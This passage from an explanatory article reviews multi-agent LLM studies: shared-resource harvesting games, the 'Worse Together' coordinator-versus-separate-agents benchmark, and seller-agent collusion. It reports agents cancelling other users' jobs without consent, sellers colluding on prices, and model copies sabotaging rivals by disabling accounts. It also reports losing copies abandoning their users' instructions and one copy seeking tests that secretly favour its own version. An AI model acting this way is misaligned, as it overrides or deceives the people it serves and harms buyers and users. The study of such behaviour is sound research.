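With plain reasoning, the pool lasted about three rounds. The wording of the problem affected how long it lasted, even though the arithmetic stayed the same. The pool lasted 5.6 rounds on average when it was described as a lake of fish, but only 1.4 when it was described as a river shared by factories.

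Yuan and colleagues traced the failures to two mistakes. Some copies asked for half the pool, which is sustainable for one harvester but not for five. Copies that tried to predict what their partners would do expected them to harvest heavily, so they took more before the others could. The third row of the table is for the self-check by Hayler and colleagues from the game with the light. The last row is for the scene-based method that also worked for coloured balls, in which each copy works out the sustainable harvest and divides it by the number of copies.

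The prompts led these copies to keep to a fair division, but that does not make the division an equilibrium. Suppose all five take 10 units a round and plan to split the final 100 evenly. A copy that keeps to the plan from round 9 onwards collects another 50 units. If it instead takes 60 in round 9, the pool is emptied, and that copy ends up with 10 more units than under the plan while the other four each end up with 40 fewer. A team would never want this change, because it lowers the total by 150.

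The division also depends on every copy getting the arithmetic right every time. In longer games of up to 120 rounds, half the runs with this method had ended by round 12 in the pasture version and by round 28 in the pollution version. These runs typically failed in a single round, in which the copies divided the whole pool instead of the sustainable half.

With 100 copies, each copy's fair share of the sustainable harvest is half a unit, but harvests must be whole numbers. The pool survives only if half the copies take one unit and the others take none, so the copies now have to act differently from one another as well as hold back.

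### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

Most users' requests are less directly opposed than this, because some users can wait or accept a substitute. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied such cases as part of Anthropic's fellows programme. They compared one *coordinator* that serves all the users with a group in which each user has a separate agent. They ran 77 scenarios in four environments, using Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 throughout and adding two versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra) and Qwen3.8-Max in some of them:

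- *Token budget.* Between 4 and 16 researchers want more computing jobs than a shared budget covers. The score is the value of the finished jobs, relative to the best possible plan.
- *Merge queue.* Four developers need shared test machines to get their fixes into a release before a deadline. The score is the value of the fixes that make it, again relative to the best plan.
- *Clinic.* Agents for 17 to 52 callers share a full calendar. Success means booking an urgent patient in time and rebooking the patient who gave up the slot.
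- *Personal assistants.* Between 4 and 16 users share a food order or a booking. Success means that the final order honours one user's special request.

Separate agents did worse in all four environments, even when they could message one another:

| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
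| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, facts scattered across calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| Personal assistants | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

Without messages, separate agents scored 7% and 2% on the token budget. Paliskara and colleagues plan to release every environment except the merge queue as MAMUBench, a benchmark of 74 scenarios.

The gap has several causes, since a coordinator sees every request at once, makes all the decisions and has no single user to favour. Adding a test with separate agents that all serve one goal would better isolate the effect of conflicting goals.

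### Why larger groups stall

In one token-budget scenario, four users have jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically. If nobody intervenes, they use up the budget in about five hours, although most need 15 hours to finish. One user, Rosa, says her jobs can wait until Friday. But if only Rosa's agent withdraws her jobs, the budget still runs out in about seven and a half hours.

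A single agent therefore achieves little by stepping aside. It can still help its own user by assigning more workers to that user's jobs so that the jobs finish before the money runs out. It can also cancel other users' jobs, because the system does not check who owns them.

Agents running GPT or Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode on average, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 was also used to judge whether there was consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, so better group results came partly from agents overriding individual users.

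Larger groups tended to do less. When the group grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, so the number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. In 96% of the episodes with 16 GPT-5.6 Terra agents, no agent tried to act during the last third. Low scores were associated with low participation, late starts and especially tokens used on jobs that never finished.

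### Which remedies worked where

For the token budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own, which raised the score at every group size, whether the leader controlled all the jobs or only gave advice. A leader instructed to rank jobs by value scored higher than the coordinator in groups of 4 and 8 users, but not 16. This comparison favours the leader somewhat, because it was told to reject equal shares and seek the most good per token, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

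At the merge queue, a leader without guidance lowered scores. In the hardest scenario, they fell from 65% to 38% for Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5. The agents struggled mainly with the order of the fixes. Separate agents merged the more valuable of two fixes first only 19% to 49% of the time, no better than a random order. Without a leader, Opus 5 agents scored 97% in the hardest scenario once they knew the release manager's priorities. Sonnet 5 agents scored 67% with the priorities alone and 95% when the instructions also told the owner of the lowest-ranked fix to stand down. These trials had only four or five episodes per scenario.

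In the clinic, messages often did not help. In the episodes that both groups ran, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time without messages and 70% with them. All the agents could read the same patient notes, so they could share facts without sending messages.

Some patients' facts were split between callers. In one scenario, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks only to move next week's test. His daughter later mentions to another agent that he has started an antibiotic, which means he needs the test today. For 80% of the patients Opus 5 missed in such cases, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. The agents often booked a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment.

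The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 under stricter instructions to book urgent patients, act on news from relatives and finish the booking before doing anything else. Both rates were higher than the coordinators', but the coordinators did not receive these instructions.

The personal assistants had a timing problem, as the dining philosophers did. In one scenario, Darius has coeliac disease and asks his colleagues not to spend the shared budget on expensive certified dishes for him. His agent can pass on his request, but the agent that places the order may check out before reading it. Across the scenarios, the special request went to the ordering agent at least 94% of the time, but that agent could see it at checkout only 47% to 67% of the time.

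Giving one agent control of the checkout had almost no effect. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed episodes with a rule in the ordering software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these episodes, compared with 46% in an unchanged rerun, and Sonnet 5 in 62%, compared with 30%. Written house rules helped less reliably, and 73% of Opus 5 episodes with them still included an edit that went against the user's request.

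### When sellers cooperate and buyers pay

Whether a joint result is good depends on whose interests are counted. Anthropic had three to eight agents buy goods at the same wholesale price and resell them, with instructions to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without a direct channel, they used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

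A simple example shows why this can last. Suppose five sellers each pay 10 per item, and 100 buyers each choose the lowest price. If all five charge 15, each serves 20 buyers and earns 100 per round. A seller who charges 14.99 instead serves all 100 buyers and earns 499 in that round. But if the others respond by cutting their prices to 10, later profits disappear, so the first cut pays only if the game will end within about five rounds. Because the listings are public, sellers can notice a cut and respond to it without communicating.

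High prices are therefore good for every seller and can be an equilibrium, but each buyer pays 5 more than the wholesale price. If the sellers failed to coordinate, they would earn lower profits and the buyers would pay lower prices.

Matching prices do not prove collusion, since competing sellers with equal costs may all end up charging the wholesale price. Anthropic describes the sellers as colluding without a private channel but does not report how far their prices stayed above wholesale. It also does not compare copies of one model with a mixture of models, so it is unclear how much the copies' similarity contributed to the result.

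### One model for all users

Serving every user with the same model can make a shared resource easier to overload. Suppose 100 agents each choose one of two time slots, and each slot has room for 60. If every agent tosses its own fair coin, a slot overflows about 3.5% of the time, but if the agents are copies that all default to the same slot, that slot overflows every time. The flooded job queue, the simultaneous defections and the coding agents that chose the same branch name all fit this pattern.

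But a developer can also correct all the copies together, and new instructions were enough to do this in GovSim and the clinic. A new model can have a similar effect. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage the others, for example by disabling accounts or repeatedly stopping their programs.

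The outcome of these conflicts depended strongly on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, but 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Anthropic does not say whether it trained for this, so the result does not show that developers can reliably produce such a change. Mythos-class copies often locked out their rivals before reaching a truce, so more capable models were not always gentler.

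A truce can also leave some users without what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies held a contest to see whose version ran best, and the losers abandoned their own users' instructions. The copy working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own version.

One developer's control works less well if other models use the same resource. If one developer chose the road for every driver in Pigou's example, it could bring the average down to 45 minutes. Suppose instead that it serves only half the drivers, and a rival always sends the other half down the narrow road. To minimise its own users' average time, the developer should send half of them down each road, which brings the overall average to about 49 minutes. Its users average 52.5 minutes and the rival's average 45, so its users would gain by switching.
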